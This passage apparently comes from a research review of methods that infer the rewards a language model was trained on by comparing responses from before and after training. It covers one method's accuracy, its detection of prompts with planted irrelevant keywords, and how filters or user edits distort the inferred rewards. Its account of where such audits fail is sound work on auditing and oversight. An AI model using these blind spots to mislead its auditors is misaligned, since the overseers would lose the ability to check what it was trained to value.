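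*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also compares responses from before and after training, but it infers a probability distribution over rewards. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text and that the later model's response is usually better. For models trained to avoid toxic language, the inferred reward was higher for the later model's response in 75% of held-out pairs at about one billion parameters and 77% at eight billion. For models trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% at both sizes.

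The distribution helps find inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable. In a test with irrelevant keywords planted in some prompts, the uncertainty of the inferred reward separated those prompts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

Bou and colleagues process the data in five rounds and treat the narrowing distribution as evidence that ambiguity is falling, but this interpretation deserves some caution. The distribution was far narrower after five rounds than after a single-round analysis, yet accuracy on pairs was 75% after five rounds and 76% after one. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same final distribution however one divided the data. A distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if somebody has altered the responses.

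### Filtered responses and edited drafts

Both methods sample directly from the models, and neither paper considers responses that a filter or a person changed before anyone recorded them. Deployed systems often have such filters. Suppose a filter lets response y through with probability g(y) and otherwise asks the model for another. The auditor then infers

R(x, y) + β log g(y) + a term that depends only on x.

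If the filter blocks nine in ten responses of some kind, their inferred reward falls by 2.3β, even if training did nothing to discourage them. Passing the earlier model's responses through the same filter would remove the error, because g(y) then cancels from the ratio. Responses that the filter always blocks would still be missing from the data.

That remedy fails if the filter replaces responses instead of asking for new ones. Suppose training leaves the model's own refusal rate unchanged at 1% of requests but cuts its toxic responses from 20% to 4%, and the filter turns every toxic response into a refusal. If only the later model has the filter, recorded refusals rise from 1% to 5%, and training seems to have encouraged refusing. If both models have it, recorded refusals fall from 21% to 5%, and training seems to have discouraged refusing.

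The language model's proposals are its raw samples, drawn before the filter acts, and they avoid both errors. But they have the same limitation as the robot's proposals. If the filter was active during training and the model was rewarded for the filtered response, the raw samples may contain flaws that went unpenalized because the filter removed them.

Edited drafts are a more informative record. When an assistant drafts a letter and the user changes it before sending it, the draft is the proposed action and the sent letter is the executed one. The draft is evidence about the assistant's reward, and the changes are evidence about the user's, since the user presumably thought the new version was enough of an improvement to justify the effort of editing. An auditor who treats the sent letters as the assistant's own output will mix evidence about the two rewards.

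Edits can also reflect knowledge instead of preference. If the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", they probably know when the meeting is. If a method learns rewards from edits but has no access to the user's calendar, it might infer a preference for Thursdays.
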